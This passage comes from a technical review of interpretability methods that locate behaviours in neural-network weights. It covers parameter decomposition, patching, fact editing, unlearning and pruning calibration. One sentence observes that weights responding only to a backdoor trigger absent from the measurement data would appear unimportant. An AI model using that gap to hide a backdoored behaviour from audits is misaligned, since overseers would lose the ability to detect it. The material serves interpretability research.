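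The facts were artificial, however, and the method needs a fine-tuned model for comparison. One of its tests can also be reproduced exactly by patching activations. The actor's name affects later tokens only through its keys and values, so using fine-tuned weights at the name has the same effect on those tokens as copying in the keys and values those weights produce.

### What a component reads and writes

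Parameter decomposition needs only one model. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* tested APD on Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, which compresses its inputs and then tries to reconstruct them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

In the smaller version, x has five numbers, most of them usually zero, and Wx has only two. The columns of W, one for each input, point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so all five inputs share the two hidden units.

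In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, APD found five components, one for each column of W. The component for the first input contains that input's column and zeros elsewhere, so it reads the first input and writes one direction in the hidden layer. On average, the components had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true columns and 0.893 of their length. In a larger version with 40 inputs and 10 hidden units, the figures were 0.996 and 0.935. Since the components must add up to W, the missing part of each column must be in the other components, so the separation is very good but not perfect. The smaller version was also difficult to train and needed a special adjustment.

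Suppose the first column is (1, 0) and the third is (−0.81, 0.59). The first hidden unit represents the first input and helps to represent the third, so the two representations overlap. If a researcher sets that unit to zero while only the third input is active, the signal returned for the third input drops from 1 to 0.35. Removing the component that writes the first input's representation leaves the signal at 1, because that component never reads the third input and a separate component writes the third input's representation.

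Singular value decomposition could not have found these components. W has rank two, so the decomposition would split it into at most two pieces, and at least one piece would have to be used for several inputs.

In this model, though, setting the first input to zero has almost the same effect as removing its component. A researcher can patch the inputs directly because they already correspond to the mechanisms. In a language model, nobody knows in advance which directions to patch, so finding what a component reads would be useful.

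### When removing an edge is the same as removing a weight

The equivalence in the toy model is an example of a more general objection: path patching can also isolate a single connection. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) gives the calculation for a connection, or edge, from component A to component B:

new input to B = old input to B − output of A + replacement output of A

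If the replacement is zero, B runs as if A had contributed nothing. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) defines zero ablation of an edge this way. When a single weight joins two neurons, zero-ablating the edge between them has the same effect as setting the weight to zero, as in the one-neuron network. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2023) treats interventions on paths between adjacent layers as equivalent to interventions on weights.

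The equivalence is less direct in a transformer. Head B reads the whole residual stream through one set of matrices, so no weight belongs only to the connection from head A. Changing B's matrices to block the directions that A writes to would also block anything else written along them. Path patching can therefore remove a connection that has no weight of its own.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a related result for whole components. Suppose a component with activation c adds Wc to the residual stream, and P is a projection that picks out the directions to remove. A researcher can edit the matrix or the activation, but the result is the same:

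(W(I − P))c = W((I − P)c)

Everything later in the network receives the same input, so it computes the same values. Khemais checked this on five small transformers with 400 inputs each. The two methods' results differed by at most 0.0000077 logits, which is rounding error, while the typical gap between the two candidate answers was 4 to 8 logits.

This equality holds on every input, so applying the same removal to the activation at every token position, on every input, would reproduce the weight edit completely. Some replacements other than zero also have an equivalent weight edit. For example, replacing an activation with a fixed average has the same effect as removing its outgoing weights and adding a constant to the component's output. The advantage of a weight intervention is that it stays fixed across inputs. In the double-addition experiment, Csordás and colleagues could remove one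 set of weights and then test the same altered network on any sum. Patching with values from other runs would have needed a new donor problem and new replacement values for each test.

Patching from another input can give very different results from removing weights, but Khemais found that the difference comes mainly from the replacement value. Patching measures how much a component's contribution differs between two inputs, while removal measures the size of its contribution on one of them. Suppose two components' contributions add up to a score, and the sign of the score determines the answer. On the first input each contributes −0.5, for a total of −1. On the second each contributes 1, for a total of 2. Patching either component from the second input into the first raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer, which makes that component look decisive. Removing either one raises the score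 only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same and the component looks dispensable.

Khemais observed something similar in a small transformer trained to look up values by key. A marker in each question showed whether its key was disguised. Copying the first MLP's output from one type of question to the other moved the model's output slightly past the donor's (median recovery 1.043) and changed the top answer 85% of the time. When Khemais removed the corresponding directions from the weights, the model still answered 57% of the affected questions correctly. Nearly all its errors came from reading the disguised key literally, so the edit had damaged the decoding step but left the lookup intact. By the equality above, removing the same directions from the activation would have given the same result.

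The equality is harder to use when several components change at once. Removing a head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, so an MLP value saved from a normal run is no longer correct. In some of Khemais's tests, predictions based on saved values were off by more than 10 logits. Recomputing the MLP after removing the head avoids this error.

Weight Patching also has an equivalent in activations. Transplanting a neuron's tuned weights into the base model gives the output those weights produce from the base model's inputs. The activation patch that Sun and colleagues used gives the output the same weights produce from the tuned model's inputs, which already include the effects of every earlier layer. This difference in inputs is why the two methods can separate a source from a relay. A researcher could reproduce the transplant's result by patching in the first output as an activation,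 but would have to calculate that output using the tuned weights, since neither model produces it in a normal run.

### Tying weights back to features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use activations to label the directions that weight components read and write, and to choose between possible decompositions. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns rank-one weight components together with features that describe the residual stream. Each feature controls one component, which is on only when the feature is active. The active components must together reproduce the output of the weight matrix.

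Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on one matrix in each of three models, using an odd-one-out test like the one Bushnaq and colleagues used for VPD. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

They also checked whether what a component writes matches what its activity suggests. For each component, they found the feature it affected most in a separately trained sparse autoencoder, then had a language model judge whether the two had similar meanings. ASPD's pairs matched better than random pairs in all three models. VPD's pairs matched better than random by a smaller margin in GPT-2 and Qwen, and no better than random in Gemma. These comparisons may understate what VPD can do, since its developers used it to decompose all the layers of a small model together.

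Cao and colleagues used ASPD to decompose all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and examined how the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", where the answer should be "Mary". They found a component in one early attention head that responds to repeated names, and another in a later head that responds to repeated patterns. Both write information that is read by a third head, which helps stop the model from repeating "John". Removing one pair of query and key components from the third head greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name. Earlier research had already identified these heads, but the decomposition showed which parts of their weights write the information and which parts read it.

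They also traced a change of meaning within a single MLP. One component reads features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox, and it interacts strongly with a second component that writes features for news in general. A list of the features before and after the MLP would include both sets, but not the weights that connect them.

To get these labels, ASPD gives up the requirement that its components add up to the original weights. Cao and colleagues left out the loss that enforces this because that loss had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. The components therefore only have to imitate the matrix on the activations seen in training, much like a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues show is a special case of their approach. The components are evidence of what a matrix reads and writes on ordinary text, but weaker evidence that the network's own weights divide up in the same way.

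## Does finding the weights make it easier to change the behaviour?

If a method has correctly found the weights that produce a behaviour, changing those weights should alter the behaviour and little else, so editing is a natural test of localisation. Editing also has practical uses, such as correcting a wrong fact or removing private information that a model has memorised.

### Causal tracing

The best-known attempt to guide edits by localisation started from activations. In 2022, Meng and colleagues studied how language models recall facts using causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three steps:

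1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that it can no longer identify the landmark.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one token position, usually in several neighbouring layers at once.

The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. On average, the largest effects were in early layers. Meng and colleagues therefore designed an editing method, ROME, that changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the output weights of a single MLP. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME edits the MLP in layer 6. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers. Both methods are good at replacing facts.

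If tracing explains their success, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing locates the particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it with a false one at nine different layers. They measured success with a rewrite score:

score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

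where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT work well. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect increased this only to 94.8%.

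ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and on other tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, a task that closely resembles causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

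### Why tracing did not find the best layers

One explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose an MLP in layer 15 adds 5 to the logit of "Seattle" when the prompt mentions the Space Needle. An edit to layer 6 that adds 10 to the logit of "Rome" changes the answer, but layer 15 still adds 5 to the logit of "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, although only some do. They conclude that tracing shows where activations carry information, which is a different question from where to edit.

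Tracing may also mislocate that information. *TULIP* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, points out that the model receiving the restored activations already stores the fact. An activation that only identifies the Space Needle could bring back the answer "Seattle" because later layers supply the city.

Other evidence suggests the edits leave the original facts in place. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), ROME and MEMIT disrupt the attention that normally retrieves a fact. A sparse mask trained on a small set of edits could recover the original answers for other edited facts, which would be impossible if each edit changed only the weights specific to its own fact. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), adding a prefix to the prompt restored support for the original answer after a MEMIT edit.

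The best layer to edit also depends on the editing method. In *Behemoth* (2026), which used models trained on synthetic facts, activation patching showed that the first MLP was the most important at the subject of the sentence. ROME also worked best there, but fine-tuning worked best in the last layers. It is possible both that patching mislocates some facts and that edits override others.

### Editing one subcomponent by hand

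Causal tracing locates activations, usually across whole layers, so its failure does not show that weight-level methods would fail too. Bushnaq and colleagues tried a more precise edit with VPD. They wanted their small language model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Making "o" more likely after every colon would not work, because most colons are not part of emoticons.

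The researchers found six subcomponents in the output matrix of the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon and have little or no activity elsewhere, even on the same characters. They edited one of these subcomponents by changing its writing direction, U, to point strongly in the direction that makes the model predict "o". They left its reading direction, V, unchanged, so it still responded to emoticons. The edit has no effect wherever the subcomponent's activation, V·a, is zero.

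Bushnaq and colleagues report that the edit clearly had the intended effect. They compared it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. They trained LoRA on the same matrix to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon and leave other predictions unchanged, then measured side effects on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon's first character and on text in general.

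With 10 training examples, LoRA gave a better trade-off than the manual edit on the surrounding tokens, but not on general text. With 947 examples, it gave a better trade-off on both. LoRA also benefited from VPD, because its training examples were places where the chosen subcomponent was causally important. The experiment shows that a researcher can make a predictable edit without any training examples, but not that the edit is better than fine-tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked, because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

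### Targeted decomposition

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute if the aim is to edit one behaviour. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) introduces a version of decomposition that looks only for subcomponents that matter on chosen inputs and leaves the other weights as a remainder. It trains on those inputs and on general text. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can remove any part of the remainder, so the subcomponents have to produce the right output without it. On general text, the remainder stays fully on and handles whatever the subcomponents don't.

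Training on general text as well as the chosen inputs is important for editing, because a subcomponent trained only on the chosen inputs can also respond to activation directions that never occur in them. This has no effect during training, but removing the subcomponent could disrupt the model's output on unrelated text. The results still depend on which inputs the researcher chooses.

Vigouroux and Sharkey applied the method to the model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, targeting CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The method used about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972. They then ran a submodel made of only these subcomponents. Its predictions diverged from the original model's by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language tested, where it often repeated a single word, such as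 "the" in English.

A divergence of 0.6 is still substantial. It means the submodel assigns about 45% less probability than the original model to the tokens the original predicts, taking the geometric mean. At a divergence of 2, the reduction is about 86%. The submodel therefore captures much of what the original model does with CSS, but it is not a close copy.

Removing the model's ability to write CSS was harder than extracting it. Vigouroux and Sharkey could not delete all 1,638 subcomponents, because many are also active on other text. They instead looked for subcomponents that were often active on CSS but rarely on general text. One helped predict units such as "px" after a number, and another responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing individual subcomponents like these made the model's predictions worse on CSS but did not change them on other languages.

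The clearest edits were in a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The model had memorised two common lines of code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 subcomponents involved in these two completions. Removing the subcomponents specific to one completion erased that completion with almost no effect on other text. When they decomposed the model using only the two prompts, without general text, removing any subcomponent had large side effects.

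They also made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np" by swapping the U vectors within each of two pairs of subcomponents. They scaled the vectors to allow for differences in V·a. If V·a is 2 for the numpy subcomponent and 4 for the pandas one, the numpy subcomponent's new U has to be twice as long as the pandas subcomponent's original U to have the same effect. The swaps worked, and predictions barely changed on most other text, including places where the model expected "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. These were the only two pairs they tried. The swaps' success is strong evidence for the decomposition because its training did not optimise for swaps.

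Short memorised strings are a relatively easy target, however. A model may also have several mechanisms for the same job. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for subcomponents whose removal harmed the extracted circuit but hardly affected the full model, which would suggest that the rest of the model contained a backup. They found some signs of a backup for CSS, but no clear sign for numpy and pandas. Removing only the subcomponents they found for CSS might therefore leave a backup working.

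### Comparing weight-based and activation-based guidance

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared edits guided by activation patching with edits guided by parameter decomposition on the same model. The closest studies compare other methods, mostly for unlearning.

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) compared two ways of removing an unwanted capability. One deleted the neurons that were most active on the unwanted material and least active on other material. The other deleted individual weights, scoring each by the product of the activations before and after it. Deleting weights worked much better. Both methods used activations to choose what to delete, so this result supports editing smaller units, but not necessarily choosing them by something other than activations. Using gradients to choose what to change worked better still.

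Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, 2025) taught two language models facts about fictitious authors, then tried to make them forget a tenth of these facts. In each test, unlearning could change only 10% of the models' value vectors, the outgoing weights of MLP neurons. The table gives their overall score for forgetting the chosen facts while retaining the rest; higher is better.

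| How they chose the value vectors | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Gradients (MemFlex) | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| Weight attribution (WAGLE) | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random selection did best in both models. MemFlex and WAGLE may have been at a disadvantage, because Lee and colleagues had to adapt them to score value vectors. A second experiment avoided this problem by fixing the location in advance. They taught a model the facts by changing only a random 10% of its value vectors, then tried to remove the facts by changing either the same vectors or a different 10%. Changing the same vectors gave no significant advantage with any of four unlearning methods.

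Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, found more benefit from knowing the location. They trained models to memorise the personal details of groups of invented people, storing each group's details in a separate 5% of the eligible weights. They then measured how well each unlearning method targeted the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, no existing method scored above 0.515, including AlphaEdit, which uses causal tracing to choose its layers. A simple method given the right locations scored 0.915.

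After Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on other people's details, the models treated with the method that had access to the right locations leaked the fewest supposedly removed email addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers, an existing method that did not use localisation prevented leaks equally well.

Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention but did not try to recover the facts, so both results could be right. Finding the weights may barely affect how a model answers right after an edit but make the change last longer. However, Boglioni and colleagues compared their method with other unlearning methods, not with the same method applied to random weights, so some of its advantage may not come from the location. Both studies confined the knowledge to chosen weights, whereas ordinary training may spread it more widely.

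*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied concepts that models had learned in ordinary training. It found that existing unlearning methods hardly changed the parameter vectors that encode a concept. Ablating those vectors directly removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

### What a successful edit proves

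An edit can succeed even at a location that has no special connection with the behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed this for truthfulness. Earlier researchers had found the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and shifting those activations made a model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch shifted the activations of random heads instead, this often had no noticeable effect, which seemed to confirm that the original 16 were special.

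Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, changing random heads often worked as well as changing the original 16, and about as well as changing every head. They also tested 24 single heads picked at random. Five were just as effective on their own, and none of the five had activations that were especially good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The simpler edits had made the original heads look more important than they were.

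The same problem affects weight edits, particularly when training can set the new values to anything. Removing a weight allows much less freedom. If the behaviour disappears, the model probably depended on that weight, although setting it to zero can also disrupt later layers. Swapping the numpy and pandas vectors is also fairly restrictive, because both vectors come from the model's own weights.

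The emoticon edit is weaker evidence, because it adds a strong new signal that could override the model's usual prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues also left unchanged five other subcomponents in the same matrix that respond to emoticons. The edit's success is good evidence that the chosen subcomponent detects emoticons, but not that it normally determines how the model completes them. Removing that subcomponent and measuring the effect on how the model completes ordinary emoticons would test this more directly.

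## How much does a weight's importance depend on the inputs used to measure it?

A weight keeps the same value on every input, but it affects the model's output more on some inputs than on others. In the one-neuron network h = ReLU(2·x1 + 3·x2), the input (0,1) multiplies the weight of 2 by zero, so a researcher who tested only that input would conclude that the weight does nothing. Any single figure for a weight's importance across many inputs depends on which inputs the researcher includes and how often each one occurs.

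The usual summary is the expected rise in loss when the weight goes to zero:

importance of w = Σ p(x)·[L(x; θ with w = 0) − L(x; θ)]

Here L is the model's loss on input x, and p(x) is the share of x in the input distribution, meaning the inputs used for the measurement. The network determines the term in brackets, but the researcher chooses p. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim estimate this sum when they measure the change in cross-entropy for single weights.

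### A rare but important weight

Suppose weight A matters on only one input in 10,000, where removing it raises the loss by 3 nats (units based on natural logarithms). This cuts the probability of the right answer on that input to about a twentieth of what it was. Averaged over all inputs, the loss rises by 0.0003, which is A's importance. Removing weight B raises the loss by 0.001 on every input, which lowers the probability of the right answer by about 0.1%. B's importance is more than three times A's, even though removing B has a tiny effect on any one input.

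Sampling adds a second problem. The probability that a random sample of 5,000 inputs contains none that need A is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61

so about 61% of the time, A appears to have no importance at all. If the sample contains one such input, the estimate is 3/5,000, or 0.0006, which is double the true value but still below B's. A overtakes B only if the sample contains two or more, which happens about 9% of the time. With 30,000 inputs the chance of missing A falls to 5%, but larger samples bring the estimate closer to 0.0003, so B still ranks higher.

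A larger sample doesn't help if its inputs are unlike those that users send. If one in 100 of users' inputs needs A, then A's importance in use is 0.03, a hundred times the measured figure. In the extreme case of a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the measuring data, the weights that respond only to the trigger have a measured importance of zero, however much data there is.

Averages can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.5 on half the inputs and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, its average effect is zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so its values can't cancel, but averaging it still hides rare effects. A high percentile is more sensitive to them. When Vigouroux and Sharkey removed single subcomponents, they measured side effects by the 99th percentile of the divergence over more than 100,000 tokens of general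 text. Even this would miss A, which would matter at only about ten of 100,000 tokens, because the 99th percentile doesn't reflect how large the divergence is at the worst thousand.

### Masks trained on part of a task

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* tests whether a mask trained on one kind of input also works on another. Csordás and colleagues used SCAN, a language task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into moves such as "JUMP JUMP". SCAN's data can be split in several ways that make the test commands systematically different from the training commands. In one split, the test commands are longer. In another, called "add jump", the training set combines other verbs with other words but includes "jump" only on its own, and the test set includes "jump" in combinations.

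Networks usually do badly on these tests, perhaps because they have never seen such commands. Csordás and colleagues ruled this out by first training an LSTM and a transformer on examples from the whole task. They then trained a mask on each split's training set and tested the masked network on that split's test set. Accuracy was much lower than with a mask trained on the whole task, because the test commands depended on some weights that the training commands had not needed. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask trained on the "add jump" split had removed almost half the weights for the move "JUMP".

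Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to recognise particular combinations instead of reusable rules, because every training set contained enough information to work the rules out. But a mask keeps only the weights that its training set requires. In the "add jump" training set, the network has to produce "JUMP" for just one command, so it may be able to do without weights that it normally uses even for that command. The experiment shows more clearly that the same weights can seem unneeded or essential for translating commands, depending on which commands the researcher uses.

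Masks trained on easy mathematical problems also consistently lost accuracy on hard ones of the same type. The problems included differentiation, linear equations and sorting.

In image classifiers, leaving out one class was enough to change which weights were selected as important. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on nine of ten classes, keeping the output weights that a mask for all ten had selected. Accuracy fell significantly on the missing class and only slightly on the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

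### Describing when a weight matters

A researcher can also try to describe the inputs on which a weight matters and check the description on new text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated this for individual MLP weights in four small models. Two were sparse, with 98% to 99% of their weights fixed at zero, and two were dense. For each weight, they found the places in a text where removing the weight changed the model's predictions most. They showed these places to a language model, which wrote short Python functions to identify them. One function, for a weight in a model of Python code, checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

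To score a function f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where f applies − normal loss) / (rise in loss with the weight removed everywhere)

They calculated a second score, the inverse, by keeping the weight only where f does not apply. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004. If keeping it only where f applies reduces that rise to 0.00004, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where f does not apply reduces the rise to 0.00038, the inverse is 0.05. The weight passes if the recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25 and f applies to no more than half the text.

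Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim estimate that 12% to 31% of the weights in the sparse models have one short, valid description. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed, which varies with the strictness of the test.

| Model | Same text as the description | One new sample | Strictest test, on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
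| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

About 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights remained when the sample changed in the sparse models, but only 47% did in Pythia, so more than half the apparent difference between Pythia's weights came from the choice of text. The descriptions could also be too simple for some weights, since the functions use only nearby tokens and can't detect, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person.

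All the samples for each model came from the same kind of text, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test whether the descriptions hold on other kinds. One of their examples suggests how a weight's importance could change with the inputs. A neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights include separate ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In code that contained only one-digit numbers, the weight for three-digit numbers would probably seem to do very little.

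### Calibration data in pruning

More evidence on the effect of changing the kind of text comes from research on pruning, which shrinks a model by removing the parts that seem to matter least. Most pruning methods estimate importance from a small sample of text called the calibration data. They use quick approximations instead of the exact rise in loss, but these approximations also depend on the inputs.

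In *GPrune-LLM*, Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons in each layer by importance. The median correlation between rankings was 0.98 when they drew a new sample from the same dataset, but 0.62 when they switched between Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper text. Some neurons' ranks hardly changed while others' changed sharply, so a ranking from one dataset may be reliable for some neurons and not for others.

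Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, measured the same effect in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Ali and colleagues chose half the experts for removal, using either general text or school-level maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The table shows the percentage of chosen experts that two selections shared, which would be 50% by chance.

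| Model | Two samples of general text | General text and maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 93.6% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 95.8% | 70.3% |
| Moonlight | 95.8% | 66.1% |

The general samples were larger than the maths sample, but even after they were cut to the same size, changing the subject altered the selection about five to six times as much as resampling did.

These differences had a large effect on what the models could do. OLMoE solved 0.7% of the problems in a maths test after half its experts were removed using general text, but 44.3% after half were removed using maths text, close to the full model's 45.5%. In both cases the router sent tokens to the remaining experts without any retraining, so the choice of experts accounts for the whole difference. Ali and colleagues suggest that maths problems use fewer experts, and that the pruning score, which partly reflects how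 often the router picks each expert, removes the ones maths problems don't use. They used only one sample of maths text, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the choice of sample.

Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results for individual weights in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*. They removed 60% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B with the SparseGPT method, using 128 passages of calibration text. The table shows how much of the original model's score the pruned model kept on four kinds of task.

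| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| MetaMath (maths problems) | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Equal mix of four kinds | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

Choosing between web pages and the mix as calibration text determines whether the model can still write code, but it hardly changes the scores in the common-sense column. A researcher who tested only common sense would therefore overlook the effect on coding.

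Some of the difference arises because SparseGPT uses the calibration text both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the ones that remain. Wanda, a simpler method, only chooses which weights to remove. With Wanda, the model kept 1.3% of its coding score after calibration on C4 and 14.7% after calibration on the mix. The choice of weights therefore matters by itself, but less than the SparseGPT results suggest. With SparseGPT, the mix's average advantage over C4 was also smaller when fewer weights were removed, falling from 18.8 points with 60% removed to 4.6 points with 30% removed.

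C4 is a common default for calibration, so these are realistic examples of mechanisms that are rare in the calibration data but common in use. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) gives another example, finding that pruning badly damages models that reason at length before answering when it is calibrated on pretraining text, and that calibrating on the models' own reasoning works better.

### Choosing the data deliberately

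A weight's importance depends on the inputs used to measure it, so a researcher can choose inputs that suit the question. Targeted decomposition uses inputs chosen this way, as in the CSS submodel. The experiments by Vigouroux and Sharkey also show what a narrow choice of inputs leaves undetermined.

Suppose the activations on the chosen inputs always point along (1,0). A subcomponent that reads the direction V = (1,0) and one that reads V = (1,7) will then have the same activation, V·a, on every chosen input, so the chosen data give no reason to prefer either one. But on an activation of (0,1), the first gives 0 and the second gives 7. Vigouroux and Sharkey saw this problem in a version of the five-input toy model of superposition. When they decomposed it using only the second input, the result was correct for that input and arbitrary for the other four. Including general data solved this,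 because the training then penalises subcomponents that are active on inputs where they aren't needed.

Even with general data, the result still depends on the chosen inputs. The toy network also contains a matrix that returns both of its inputs unchanged. With one chosen input, targeted decomposition found only the part of the matrix that this input uses, and with three it found the whole matrix.

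Narrow data can also merge separate parts. If two subcomponents in a matrix always have activations of 2 and 4 on the chosen inputs, a single subcomponent that writes 2·U1 + 4·U2 can replace them. This may be one reason a targeted decomposition of the four-layer model needed only 77 subcomponents for the two prompts about numpy and pandas, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 for the same prompts. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model for one prompt at a time, 69 of the 77 had a close match, so the 77 were not arbitrary. But the number of parts, and how finely they divided the computation, depended on the data.

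### Combining explanations of single inputs

The main way to avoid the problem of averaging is to measure importance on each input separately. VPD does this with its causal importance function, so a subcomponent can have an importance of 1 at one token position in 10,000 and 0 everywhere else. Rarity alone does not push training to drop the subcomponent, because the penalty for counting it as important and the error from leaving it out both arise only at the positions where it matters. But those positions must occur often enough in the training data for VPD to learn the subcomponent.

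Explanations of single inputs are of limited use unless they add up to an explanation of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with a giant lookup table. The table has one component for each training input, plus a leftover component that is not needed on any input but makes the components sum to the original weights. It fits every training input but is worthless as an explanation, because a researcher could build it without looking inside the network and it has no component for a new input.

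Take the network y = w·x + b, with w = 2 and b = 0, which doubles its input. If the training inputs are 1 and 3, a lookup table could consist of these components, written as (w, b):

(0, 2) for the input 1

(0, 6) for the input 3

(2, −8) as the leftover

They add up to (2, 0), as required, but the first two just store the answers as constants, and the real network has no constant.

| Components switched on | Output on 1 | Output on 3 |
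|---|---|---|
| All three (the original network) | 2 | 6 |
| The input's own component | 2 | 6 |
| The components for both inputs | 8 | 8 |
| The input's own component and the leftover | −4 | 4 |

The output is right when all or none of the supposedly unneeded components are present, but wrong when only some are. VPD requires the output to stay the same whichever of these components are present, which rules out the lookup table. A decomposition with (2, 0) as its only component would meet this requirement.

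The same requirement allows explanations to be combined. Let S1 be the components that input x1 needs and S2 the components that x2 needs. Any component in S2 but not in S1 is unneeded on x1, so its presence should make no difference there:

f(x1; S1) ≈ f(x1; S1 and S2 together)

The same holds for x2. In the one-neuron network, the input (1,0) needs the weight of 2, (0,1) needs the weight of 3, and a network with both weights still gives the right output on each input. In the lookup table, combining the components for 1 and 3 gives 8 on both. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to start from explanations of single inputs, combine them into explanations of narrow behaviours such as closing brackets, and eventually explain the whole model. However, training and testing can enforce the requirement only on the inputs they include, so it doesn't guarantee anything about behaviour that never occurs on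 those inputs.

### How far VPD meets the requirement

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their finished decomposition on 128 texts of 512 tokens each. They gave the adversary different numbers of steps to weaken the unneeded subcomponents and measured how far the output diverged from the original model's.

| Steps taken by the adversary | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
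| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the altered model gives, as a geometric mean, about 56% less probability to the tokens the original predicts. The damage is substantial, although the generated text is not complete nonsense. By 320 steps, the predictions have almost nothing in common with the original's. The model therefore needs some combinations of subcomponents that were supposedly unneeded.

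Bushnaq and colleagues consider full robustness too strict a standard because unused circuits add noise. Suppose 500 unused circuits each add 0.01 to a word's score and another 500 each subtract 0.01. Their effects sum to zero, and removing a random selection will usually change the score by less than 0.3, but an adversary that removes all the negative ones raises it by 5. None of these circuits matters much, but a strict test would force VPD to count hundreds of them as important on every input, so the explanation would no longer be short.

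They accept that such circuits play a small part in the computation, so an explanation that leaves them out is only mostly faithful. As a practical standard, they propose that a decomposition should withstand the ablations researchers are likely to perform, on the inputs those researchers care about.

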